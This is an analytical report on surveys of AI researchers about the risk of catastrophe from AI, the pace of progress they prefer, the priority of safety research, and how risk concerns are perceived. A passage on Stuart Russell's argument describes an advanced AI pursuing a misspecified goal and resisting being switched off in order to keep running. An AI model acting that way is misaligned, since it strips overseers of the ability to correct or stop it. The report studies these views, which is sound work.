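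Many individual researchers also think both very good and very bad outcomes are possible. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. The professors were not asked for the probability of a catastrophe, so some of the optimists may also have thought one possible.

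In ESPAI's 2023 wave, about a third of all respondents were optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up more than half of all respondents who did so, which means the typical researcher who takes catastrophe seriously also expects AI to turn out well. A survey that sorted researchers into optimists and pessimists would not show this.

### Seniority, region and prior thought

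Highly cited researchers are about as worried as the rest. On the impact question, 62% of respondents with at least 100 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority has little effect on the answers.

That is less clear when seniority is measured by years in the field. The share fell to 54% among people with five or more years in their current field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with at least twenty. The groups overlap, and Grace and colleagues do not say how many people are in each, so the 48% figure may be based on few answers. Still, the decline is consistent enough to suggest that researchers with more years in the field are somewhat less worried.

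Answers also varied somewhat with where people studied. Among respondents with a first degree from Asia, the median on the general extinction question was 10%, against 5% for those with one from Europe or North America. But the Asia-educated group was not more pessimistic overall. On the impact question, their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% among people who studied in North America, and both groups' median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad.

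People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. These medians are safer to use than the inconsistent 71% in Grace and colleagues' appendix. Thinking about the risk might make people more worried or, just as plausibly, worried people might think about it more. Only a panel survey could separate the two effects. The gaps between groups may also be smaller than they look, since a few people moving from 5% to 10% can change a group's median.

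### How much the probabilities are worth

A researcher who answers 10% is expressing a judgment. There are no past cases of HLMI from which to estimate a frequency, as insurers do with records of house fires. Nobody can score that judgment afterwards either, because humanity's survival would be compatible with every answer below 100%.

Respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often predict developments in their own subject poorly and that there are no established methods for making forecasts like these well. They also caution that answers to their survey vary so widely that few can be near the truth, and that small changes in wording can shift the average. They add that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes accurate. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but researchers who read the same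 papers and attend the same conferences may well make the same ones.

Their forecasts can also change quickly. In 2022 respondents collectively expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, and one year later they expected it by 2047. Their extinction estimates barely changed. The general extinction question has no deadline, so the two results are consistent, but people who thought that less time to prepare makes AI more dangerous should have raised their estimates.

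Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events, give much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The gap between these figures and ESPAI's is smaller than it first appears, because Karger's question excluded disempowerment and had a deadline. Superforecasters also earn their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Their answers are a reason to doubt the researchers' numbers but not a reliable replacement for them.

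The backlash claim is about what researchers believe, so it matters little whether 5% or 10% is the right answer. An estimate can accurately reflect how worried someone is even if it is useless as a forecast.

### Other measures of concern

Researchers who consider extinction possible may worry more about other risks. ESPAI respondents also rate how much concern various developments over the next 30 years deserve. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals and 43% for AI causing a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues point out that these ratings combine how likely a development is with how bad it would be. Researchers have already seen deepfakes, so likelihood may explain much of the difference.

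Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the 2025 one by O'Donovan and colleagues. In answer to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation when asked what worries her most. An open question also measures what comes to mind first. The result does show that ESPAI prompted researchers about a danger that few of them would raise on their own.

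People who work on these risks full-time give much higher estimates than the median conference author's 5% or 10%. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question was apparently not limited to AI, and the organisers had invited people because of their work on such dangers.

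## Whether authors want progress to be faster or slower

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still not want AI to develop more slowly, because she doubts that slowing down would make it safer or thinks the benefits justify the risk. In 2023, Grace and colleagues therefore asked separately what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2024.

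| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 (675 answers) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% | – |
| Much faster | 16% | – |
| Both slower answers | 35% | 34% |
| Both faster answers | 38% | 34% |

The 2023 total for faster progress is 38% rather than 39% because of rounding. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.hu, which reports the two totals and the share for "much slower". The 25% is the slower total minus the "much slower" share.

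The first answers on how fast authors want AI to progress date from October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. The question is not in the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, although AI Impacts says that almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those in previous waves. In the nearest 2022 questions, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as many researchers, half the funding or half as much progress in algorithms. Their answers show what they thought drove progress, but not how much of it they wanted.

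### What respondents had to assume

The pace question is about optimism, not policy. Someone who answers "somewhat slower" believes that humanity's prospects would be better if AI advanced less quickly, but may not think that a government should or could slow it down.

Some respondents may have read the question as asking how they would react to news about the rate of progress, not what rate they would choose. A researcher who learned that AI was advancing much faster than expected might conclude that new medical treatments were coming sooner, and feel more optimistic, without wanting anyone to speed AI up. AI Impacts tested and refined its new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students and others. This should have removed the worst ambiguities, but it cannot show how many of the 675 respondents read the question this way.

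The instruction about all projects removes a common objection to slowing down, which is that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones, or one country to another. A researcher who would oppose a pause by American companies alone, because Chinese companies would catch up, can answer "much slower" without contradiction. This makes the answers easier to interpret, since two people who agree about the best pace but disagree about foreign rivals should give the same answer. But the answers are about a world in which everyone slows down together. Someone would have to arrange that, and a respondent may think it impossible.

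Because of the same instruction, respondents could not ask for a selective slowdown, such as slower progress on the most powerful general-purpose models but faster progress on medical diagnosis or on methods for keeping AI under control. Someone who wanted that combination might reasonably have picked any of the three middle answers.

None of the answers includes a number, so "somewhat slower" could mean a tenth slower or half the speed. AI Impacts was more precise elsewhere in the survey, giving "a factor of ten" as an example when it asked whether technological improvement would speed up dramatically after HLMI. The pace question also covers only five years, so a respondent who wanted a slow start followed by rapid progress would give the same answer as one who wanted AI to advance slowly permanently.

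The question does not cover pauses, bans, treaties or inspections. Anyone who wanted AI progress to stop for five years would presumably have chosen "much slower", so very few of the 2023 respondents can have wanted that. But prohibition advocates often ask for less. The public statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence only, and a researcher could sign it while hoping that machine translation and protein modelling advance as fast as possible. Support for such a ban could therefore exceed the 5% who answered "much slower", and the 35% who chose either slower answer is not an estimate of it.

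### One set of answers, several headlines

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents preferred faster progress, 35% preferred slower progress and 27% preferred the current speed. Depending on which side the 27% are counted with, the same result gives a 62% majority for AI advancing no faster than it does now or a 65% majority for it advancing at least as fast. Campaigners for and against a pause could therefore each accurately claim a majority.

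The lead of 3.7 percentage points for faster progress means little, because with 675 answers chance alone could move the gap by more than six points in either direction. The median respondent chose the current speed.

The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* presents these answers as evidence on whether AI development needs a pause, and calls the picture undecided. The article introduced the word "pause", which respondents never saw. It also correctly notes that "much faster" was three times as popular as "much slower". This supports the view that authors favoured speed in 2023 better than the overall lead does. Most respondents with strong preferences wanted faster progress, though only a fifth of all respondents chose either of the two extreme answers.

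Grace and colleagues concluded more cautiously that respondents disagreed about the direction of change and that large departures from the current speed were less popular. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they wrote that the disagreement was over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future. This goes slightly beyond the question, because a person can feel more optimistic about one pace without concluding that it would be better overall, but it is much closer to the question's wording than reading the answers as a verdict on a pause.

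The result also shows that researchers can be concerned about catastrophe without wanting slower progress. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance, while only 35% of those who answered the pace question preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was in the first group, 23% of respondents would share that concern and still prefer the current speed or a faster one. The true share is probably higher, since some people must want slower progress for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or misinformation. Nearly all respondents answered the question about HLMI's impact, so anyone with the anonymised data could calculate the actual overlap.

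A worried researcher can have good reasons for not wanting a slowdown. She may expect AI to prevent more deaths than it risks causing, or agree with Nora Belrose that holding back now leads to a more sudden jump later. She may also think the danger depends on how much safety research people do rather than how many years they have to do it. Someone who thinks disaster is equally likely, but that safety research is mainly short of time, would want a slowdown.

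### What changed between 2023 and 2024

Between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the share preferring slower progress barely changed, from 35% to 34%, while the share preferring faster progress fell from 38% to 34%. That fall is uncertain because the three totals Portfolio.hu reports for 2024 add up to only 97%, and rounding cannot explain the whole gap. If the missing respondents gave no opinion, 35% of the rest wanted slower progress, 30% the current speed and 35% faster progress. If they all wanted faster progress, that share would be 37%, almost the same as in 2023.

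If AI Impacts showed the pace question to the same proportion of respondents as in 2023, about 380 of the 1,580 people in its 2024 analysis answered it. With samples of that size, chance could produce a difference of about six points between the two waves, so a four-point fall in the share wanting faster progress could easily be due to which respondents happened to see the question.

The rise in "much slower", from 5% to 9%, is harder to dismiss. On the same assumption about sample size, chance would rarely produce so large an increase in so small a group. The total share who wanted slower progress stayed the same, but the proportion of them who wanted it much slower rose from about one in seven in 2023 to about one in four in 2024.

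That increase may be partly luck, because it is the largest of several changes that someone could have picked out. The response rate was also lower in 2024, and a few more researchers who were worried among those who replied would be enough to produce the increase. If it is real, it does not fit the idea that researchers were steadily losing patience with caution during 2024. It also does not show that campaigners persuaded anyone, since AI itself had changed in the meantime.

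"Current speed" also may not have meant the same thing in each wave. In 2023, 60% of respondents said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. Between the 2023 and 2024 waves, the date by which respondents collectively expected a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. If AI sped up between the waves, a researcher who was content with the speed in 2023 might have asked for slower progress in 2024 without changing her mind about the right speed.

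If researchers did think AI had sped up, a constant share answering "slower" would mean that some had come to accept a faster pace than before. Their forecast of an earlier date for HLMI does not prove that they thought AI had sped up, since they may have concluded only that HLMI was easier to build than they had supposed. A question with a fixed reference point, such as the pace of 2022, would avoid this problem.

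### Other surveys on pace, halting and regulation

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers through its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The survey asked about halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI) until such systems can be fully controlled. AGI means AI roughly as capable as people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Most respondents opposed a halt.

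In October 2026 Cybernews asked what should happen to the pace of frontier AI, the most advanced systems in development. Playtech reports that 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow it down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages fit 102 answers, one fewer than the number of participants. On that basis, 40 people wanted to slow down, 16 wanted a pause, 26 wanted no change and 20 gave some other answer.

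The Pew Research Center and a team at University College London (O'Donovan and colleagues) also published surveys in 2025. The results below cover researchers' expectations and worries, which help explain their views on the pace of progress but are no substitute for asking about it directly.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Pace of all AI progress that would make the respondent most optimistic | 675 authors from six leading venues, a random subset of those who took the survey | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
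| ESPAI, 2024 | The same | Authors from the same six venues | 34% slower, 29% current speed, 34% faster |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Halting AGI research until full control is possible | Respondents to a scientific society's survey | Most opposed |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI | About 100 people who had worked on AI papers, including preprints | 39% slow down, 16% pause temporarily, about a quarter keep the pace |
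| Pew, 2025 | Effect of AI on the United States over the next 20 years | AI experts | 56% positive |
| University College London, 2025 | The respondent's main concern about AI, in an open question | More than 4,000 AI researchers | 3% named existential risk |

Pew asked the American public the same question, and only 17% expected a positive effect, according to Portfolio.hu. An expert who expects AI to benefit the country over 20 years might want those benefits quickly, or might think the benefits depend on not rushing, so we can't infer from the experts' optimism how fast they want AI to advance.

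How respondents were recruited matters as much as how the questions were worded. Only 4% of those invited answered the University College London survey. Cybernews accepted anyone who had written or contributed to papers, peer-reviewed or not, and its respondents worked on subjects ranging from alignment to planning and autonomous systems. About 44% of them came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. This range of regions and subjects does not make the poll representative, because the roughly 100 respondents were volunteers and may share an unusual interest in the topic.

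### Wanting slower progress and opposing a halt

More than a third of authors in ESPAI would feel most optimistic with slower progress, while most of the AAAI panel's respondents rejected a halt. The two samples are different, so these answers could come from different people, but one person could also give both without contradiction.

A researcher who thinks that companies release new models faster than anyone can test them might answer "somewhat slower" to the ESPAI question and still oppose halting AGI research until full control is possible. She might doubt that anyone could ever prove full control of so complicated a system, which would make the halt permanent. She might also worry that regulators would stop her own project, or that some countries would ignore the halt. The last worry doesn't apply to the ESPAI question, which assumes that everyone slows down together.

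In 2023, six out of every seven respondents who wanted slower progress wanted it only somewhat slower. Stopping progress altogether would be a much bigger change than the one they chose.

A researcher could also support a ban on superintelligence without wanting slower progress overall. She might think that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous but the rest of AI is mostly useful, and so favour banning the first and accelerating everything else. She might well answer "somewhat faster" to ESPAI's question about pace, which would place her among the respondents who want faster progress despite her support for a ban.

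Cybernews came closer to separating these views because it let respondents choose between slowing down and pausing. Of the 56 who wanted one or the other, 40 chose slowing down, which suggests that a pause is less popular even among researchers who think development is going too fast. The result does not show how many of the 40 would accept a pause if the only alternative were to carry on as before.

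In the same poll, at least 26 of the 56 respondents who wanted to slow down or pause did not expect AI to be bad for humanity in the long term, since only 30 of all respondents expected its effect to be somewhat or extremely negative. Supporters of a slowdown also did not necessarily share the campaigners' main fear, which is misalignment, or AI pursuing the wrong goals. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of all respondents named people misusing AI, for example for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 28.2% named effects on society such as the concentration of power. Only 20.4%, or 21 people, named misalignment, so at least 35 of the 56 who wanted to slow down or pause were more worried about something else.

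Support for slower progress is poor evidence that campaigners have persuaded researchers, since many people seem to have reached that view for their own reasons. To show how many want slower progress but oppose a halt, a survey would have to ask the same respondents about both.

### Comparing the 2026 poll with 2023

More than a third of conference authors already preferred slower progress in 2023, so press coverage of the Cybernews poll can exaggerate the rise in concern. Sandle, for example, writes that the survey suggests unease about the pace is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The "more than half" in Sandle's article matches the 54.9% obtained by adding respondents who wanted a pause to those who wanted to slow down, while Playtech's headline includes only the latter.

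By the lower figure, support for slowing down rose from 35% to 39%, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 100 answers in the second survey. The higher figure gives a rise of 20 points, too much for chance alone to explain. The share wanting faster progress also looks much smaller. It was 38% in 2023, and would be only about 20% in the Cybernews poll even if everyone who gave some other answer wanted to speed up.

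Neither comparison measures a trend, though, because the questions were too different. Cybernews asked what should happen to frontier systems, whereas AI Impacts asked what pace of AI progress in general would make people optimistic. A researcher who wants the largest companies to slow down and the rest of the field to advance as before could answer "slow down" to Cybernews and "current speed" to AI Impacts. Cybernews also offered a temporary pause, which gave people who wanted slower progress another option.

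Cybernews also surveyed different people, including authors who had published only preprints, whom AI Impacts would have left out. The September warnings came between the two surveys, so some Cybernews respondents may have been reacting to them and might have answered differently in the spring.

Opinion may have changed since 2023. Researchers may well have become more cautious after the events of 2026, and a 20-point rise would not be surprising. But the latest answers to the ESPAI question date from December 2024, before those events. To measure how far authors' preferences have moved, AI Impacts would have to ask the same question of a new sample from the same six venues.

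## How much weight authors give to safety research

Authors who disagree about how fast AI should advance may still agree that more people should work on making it safe. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked authors how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. They choose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much more".

The question, as Grace and colleagues print it, defines AI safety research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not primarily at making those systems more capable. Risk reduction that comes automatically with greater capability doesn't count. For example, training a medical model on more data to make it more accurate isn't safety research, even if the model then makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

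Respondents also see four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, in order to improve safety and robustness; research on long-term existential risks from AI; formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification); and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits.

### Support in each wave

In every wave since 2022, more than two-thirds of respondents have wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

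| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | 12% | – | 34% | – |
| More | 35% | – | 36% | – |
| About the same | 41% | – | 22% | – |
| Less | 6% | – | 6% | – |
| Much less | 5% | – | 2% | – |
| "More" and "much more" together | 47–49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Number of answers | 167 | 263 | 1,329 | – |

The detailed 2023 shares come from AI Impacts. The 2024 total comes from Portfolio.hu, which does not report how many people answered the question.

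Support for more safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, far more than chance would produce even in samples this small. Few respondents ever wanted less safety research, so the growth came mainly from fewer people choosing the middle answer, whose share fell from 41% in 2016 to 22% in 2023. The share answering "much more" nearly tripled over the same period.

The two-point rises since 2022 could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the increase therefore came before the large campaigns for a pause began, and support has not visibly fallen since.

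The 2022 figure may be slightly too high if the many respondents who gave up early that year were mostly sceptics. In 2022, 263 people answered this question, about half of the 536 who finished the survey. In 2023, 1,329 people answered it, also half of those who finished. This suggests that the question came late in the survey and that people who gave up early never saw it.

As with the pace question, the baseline can change between surveys. If safety research grew after 2016, someone who wanted the same total amount in both years could have answered "more" in 2016 and "about the same" in 2023. The rise to 70% shows that a larger share of researchers thought the current effort was too small, but it doesn't show how much effort they wanted.

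#### Three figures for 2016

Published figures for the share of respondents who wanted more safety research in 2016 range from 47% to 49%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 48% in its text, but the shares in its table add up to 47%. The report on the 2023 wave gives 49% for 2016.

Rounding cannot explain the differences between the three figures if all three are based on the 167 answers that the later report counts. The percentages in the 2017 table fit that total only if 79 people answered "more" or "much more", which is 47.3%. A figure of 48% would require 80 people, and 49% would require 81 or 82. The team may have counted a slightly different set of answers each time, although neither report gives a reason. A difference of two or three people does not affect the conclusion, since the margin of error in 2016 was nearly eight points either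 way.

### What respondents may mean by safety

People who worry about extinction and people who worry about discriminatory hiring software both use the term "AI safety". In the 2023 wording test, half of the respondents were given a fifth example of safety research, which was work on problems like discriminatory hiring software.

The extra example made no significant difference (p = .564). If it had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 56% of such experiments. The samples were large enough to make a substantial effect unlikely, and the average answer probably moved by no more than about a seventh of a step on the five-step scale.

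This result allowed AI Impacts to combine the two halves and compare them with earlier waves, in which nobody saw the fifth example. It does not show that respondents had a narrow idea of safety, or that they cared equally about every kind of safety research. The original four examples already ranged from extinction to public benefits, so a fifth may have added little. Some respondents may also have skipped the examples and relied on their own understanding of the term.

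A researcher who thinks speculation about extinction wastes money could still answer "much more" because she wants better tools for interpreting models. To find out how common this is, a survey would have to show some respondents only the example about existential risk and others only the one about interpretability. Without such a test, the 70% is an upper limit on the share of respondents who wanted more of the research that campaigners for a ban care about most, unless some who wanted less safety research overall still wanted more of that kind.

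This matters for the backlash claim because hostility towards campaigners would be most likely to spread to researchers who study extinction or loss of control. It might not affect those who work on bias or formal verification.

### The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked similar questions of researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They also contacted people who had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI wave. The survey took about 17 minutes, and one in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

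Zhang and colleagues report contacting 3,030 people and receiving 524 answers, a response rate of 17%. Grace and colleagues put the number contacted at 2,652, which would make the rate 20%. The difference of 378 is close to the number of people who answered in 2016, so the smaller figure may leave out that group. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-index scores, which measure how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work.

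In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents said "AI safety" should be prioritised more than it is today. The share was the same in ESPAI's 2022 wave, but the two surveys defined the term differently. After consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues described safety as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. Unlike ESPAI, they did not exclude improvements that also make a system more useful. Almost any engineer wants a more robust product, so this broader definition probably attracted more support. Zhang and colleagues warn that the definition may account for some of the difference from 2016.

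Only 3% of respondents were hearing of AI safety for the first time, while 15% called themselves "very familiar" with it, meaning they had worked on it. Even if everyone in that 15% wanted safety to have a higher priority, at least 62% of the other respondents did too, so the majority does not depend on safety researchers favoring their own field.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, and the answers give some idea of which safety problems the researchers surveyed had in mind. The five issues that scored highest were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Value alignment, defined in the survey as AI being safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, was not among them. Researchers also considered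 it less important than the American public did in a 2018 survey, though they rated nearly every issue between "somewhat" and "very" important.

#### Whom researchers trusted

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how much they would trust each of various organisations to act in the public's interest if it were in a position to strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

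| Organisation | Average trust among researchers |
|---|---|
| Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations | above 2.0 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups | 1.89 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| US military, rated by researchers working in the United States | 0.73 |

Among the technology companies, researchers placed relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and less in Facebook and the Chinese firms. They gave the American and Chinese governments low ratings. The American public rated its trust in the US military at 1.56, twice the researchers' rating, and in the United Nations at 1.06, well below theirs.

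These ratings suggest one reason a researcher might support safety research but oppose a ban. Scientists can do the research themselves, but governments would have to enforce a ban. In 2019, researchers trusted scientific bodies far more than the two governments whose cooperation matters most. They might find an international agency more acceptable. The ratings are seven years old, though, and opinions of OpenAI in particular may have changed a great deal since.

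### Stuart Russell's argument

ESPAI also asks about one specific safety problem. Respondents read a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the main danger from advanced AI is that it can make good decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal, not that it might become conscious.

Russell's argument begins with the difficulty of stating exactly what people value. He says that when a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. A driving system whose only goal is to arrive early, for instance, would make its passengers as uncomfortable as necessary to arrive one second sooner. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, because in both cases "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

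He adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it complete almost any task. This makes a mistake in its goal harder to correct, because the system has a reason to resist being switched off.

Respondents then say how important and how difficult this problem is, and how valuable it is to work on it today compared with other problems in AI. Between 1,274 and 1,322 people answered each question in 2023.

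| Opinion of Russell's problem | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 32% |
| Not important, or not a real problem | 30% | 14% |
| Harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% |
| More valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 8% | 31% |
| As valuable | 28% | 39% |
| Less valuable | 63% | 30% |

In 2023, most respondents considered the problem important and unusually hard, but they did not generally think work on it was more valuable than other AI research. These opinions are compatible, since someone may think that nobody can make progress on an important problem until more advanced systems exist to study, or that a very hard problem is a poor use of a researcher's time. The word "today" in the question makes such answers more likely.

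Researchers can also think a problem is important without expecting a catastrophe. In their own work, they often build systems that score well on a stated objective but fail at the intended task, so they may recognise Russell's point about objectives without accepting his claim about self-preservation.

Respondents valued safety research much more in 2023 than in 2016, though they were still not enthusiastic about it. In 2016, those who thought it less valuable than other AI research outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one. By 2023 the two groups were the same size. An even split amounts to treating safety as an ordinary research topic, since respondents could hardly rate every AI problem as more valuable than the others. Grace and colleagues report the same pattern in 2022, so at least much of the change came before the campaigns for a pause.

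### Approving of the research and respecting the researchers

Respondents could call for more safety research without giving anything up, because the safety-priority question asks what "society" should do and doesn't mention where the money would come from or which other work would have to shrink. AI Impacts did not ask the same question about, say, AI for medicine, and many researchers might have wanted more of that too. A stricter test would give respondents a fixed research budget to divide between safety and other AI work, including their own speciality.

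The question about the value of working on Russell's problem is closer to such a test because it requires a comparison. While 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, only 31% thought work on this problem was more valuable than other AI research, so at least 39% of authors would give the first answer but not the second. AI Impacts seems to have put the two sets of questions to different halves of the sample, so nobody can identify the people in that 39%.

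Part of the gap arises because safety research covers much more than Russell's problem, and part because the safety-priority question asks about a change from the present level. A researcher who believes that safety receives 2% of AI funding and should receive 4% would answer "more" or even "much more", but could still think that the average safety project is worth less than her own.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 31% said that they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do such work, and 25% said that they would speak out publicly. Asking what respondents would personally risk helps separate firm commitments from general disapproval, although the answers are only predictions of what they would do.

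The survey's nearest equivalent for safety is its question on pre-publication review, in which a research institution seriously discusses a paper's ethical implications before releasing it. Such review would burden the respondents themselves, and 59% favoured it, though only 20% strongly. Respondents who wanted safety to have a higher priority were more likely to support review, so their answers about priority had some connection with what they would accept in their own work.

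None of these questions measures how much respondents respect safety researchers. A respondent may want more safety research because she thinks the people now doing it are not very good and hopes money will attract better ones. Another may admire a safety researcher's mathematics and gladly write a paper with him, but think the field gets too much attention.

The closest ESPAI comes to asking about people concerned with AI risk is a question on whether their concerns come from misunderstanding AI research, which is also different from whether colleagues respect them. A survey could measure standing directly by asking respondents whether they would advise a doctoral student to specialise in safety. An experiment could show hiring committees two CVs that are identical except that one candidate works on loss of control and the other on computer vision. If committees invited the first candidate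 less often, that would show a disadvantage the safety-priority question cannot detect, because a professor could answer that safety should be prioritised "much more" and still reject the candidate for sounding like a campaigner.

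## What surveys show about how risk-focused people are seen

In its misunderstanding question, AI Impacts asked authors how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research".

### The misunderstanding question

In 2022 and again in 2023, more than half of respondents thought misunderstanding explained these concerns at least "to a large extent".

| Concerns are due to misunderstandings | 2022 | 2023 (671 answers) |
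|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | – | 29% |
| Not much | – | 15% |
| Hardly at all | – | 2% |
| Top two answers together | 59% | 55% |

The total for the top two answers fell by four points. It should have risen if the backlash claim were right, but a change this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison ends in 2023 because Portfolio.hu reports the 2024 results on extinction, pace and safety research, but not on this question.

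The main weakness of the question is the word "people". Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a view among researchers that the general public misunderstands AI. The neighbouring question supports that reading, because AI Impacts named respondents' colleagues when it wanted respondents to think about them. It asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive (44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot). A researcher thinking of the general public could answer "almost entirely" without having any opinion of colleagues who work on safety.

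"Future risks" is just as vague, since it covers deepfakes and unemployment as well as extinction. In 2023, 86% of the respondents who rated various dangers thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. This 86% and the 55% who blamed misunderstanding for other people's concerns come from random subsets of the same sample. Because the two figures add up to 141%, at least two-fifths of authors blamed misunderstanding while having a serious concern of their own. By the same arithmetic, at least a quarter blamed misunderstanding and also wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

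Even answers about colleagues would not show their professional standing, since researchers may happily hire someone from another specialty who has misunderstood their work. AI Impacts could make the question much more useful by asking it separately about the public, campaigners for a ban and safety researchers. Similar answers for safety researchers and campaigners would be a first sign that respondents do not distinguish between the two groups.

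### How a field can misjudge its own opinion

A safety researcher's standing depends partly on what her colleagues think of her and partly on what they believe everyone else thinks. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured both researchers' own views and their beliefs about their colleagues' views, but on other subjects. They surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, several months before ChatGPT and almost a year before the pause letter.

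Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Those 327 were about 5% of all researchers who met that standard. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on mailing lists, on Twitter and at a conference. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional society, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

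Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, including one that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme, so the share who thought AI could plausibly cause serious harm was probably higher. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%).

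Most respondents rejected the catastrophe statement, but 58% agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. So interest in the subject was already common in NLP before any large campaign for a pause.

#### Guessing what colleagues think

After each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict what share of the field would agree with each one. The largest error in the survey was about scaling, which means giving existing methods more data and computing power. Respondents predicted that 47% of their colleagues would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% agreed.

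Respondents predicted by choosing one of five ranges, and Michael and colleagues treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. A made-up set of 100 guesses shows how the average could be 47%.

| Range chosen | Counted as | Number of people | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 20–40% | 30 | 27 | 810 |
| 40–60% | 50 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 60–80% | 70 | 26 | 1,820 |
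| 80–100% | 90 | 8 | 720 |
| Total | | 100 | 4,700 |

Dividing 4,700 by 100 gives 47. In this example, only 15 people chose the range that contains the right answer. Someone giving 100 colleagues a talk against scaling would expect 53 of them to reject the strong claim for scaling, when in fact 83 do. She may spend half the talk defending a position that most of them already hold, or decide that the position is too controversial and not give the talk.

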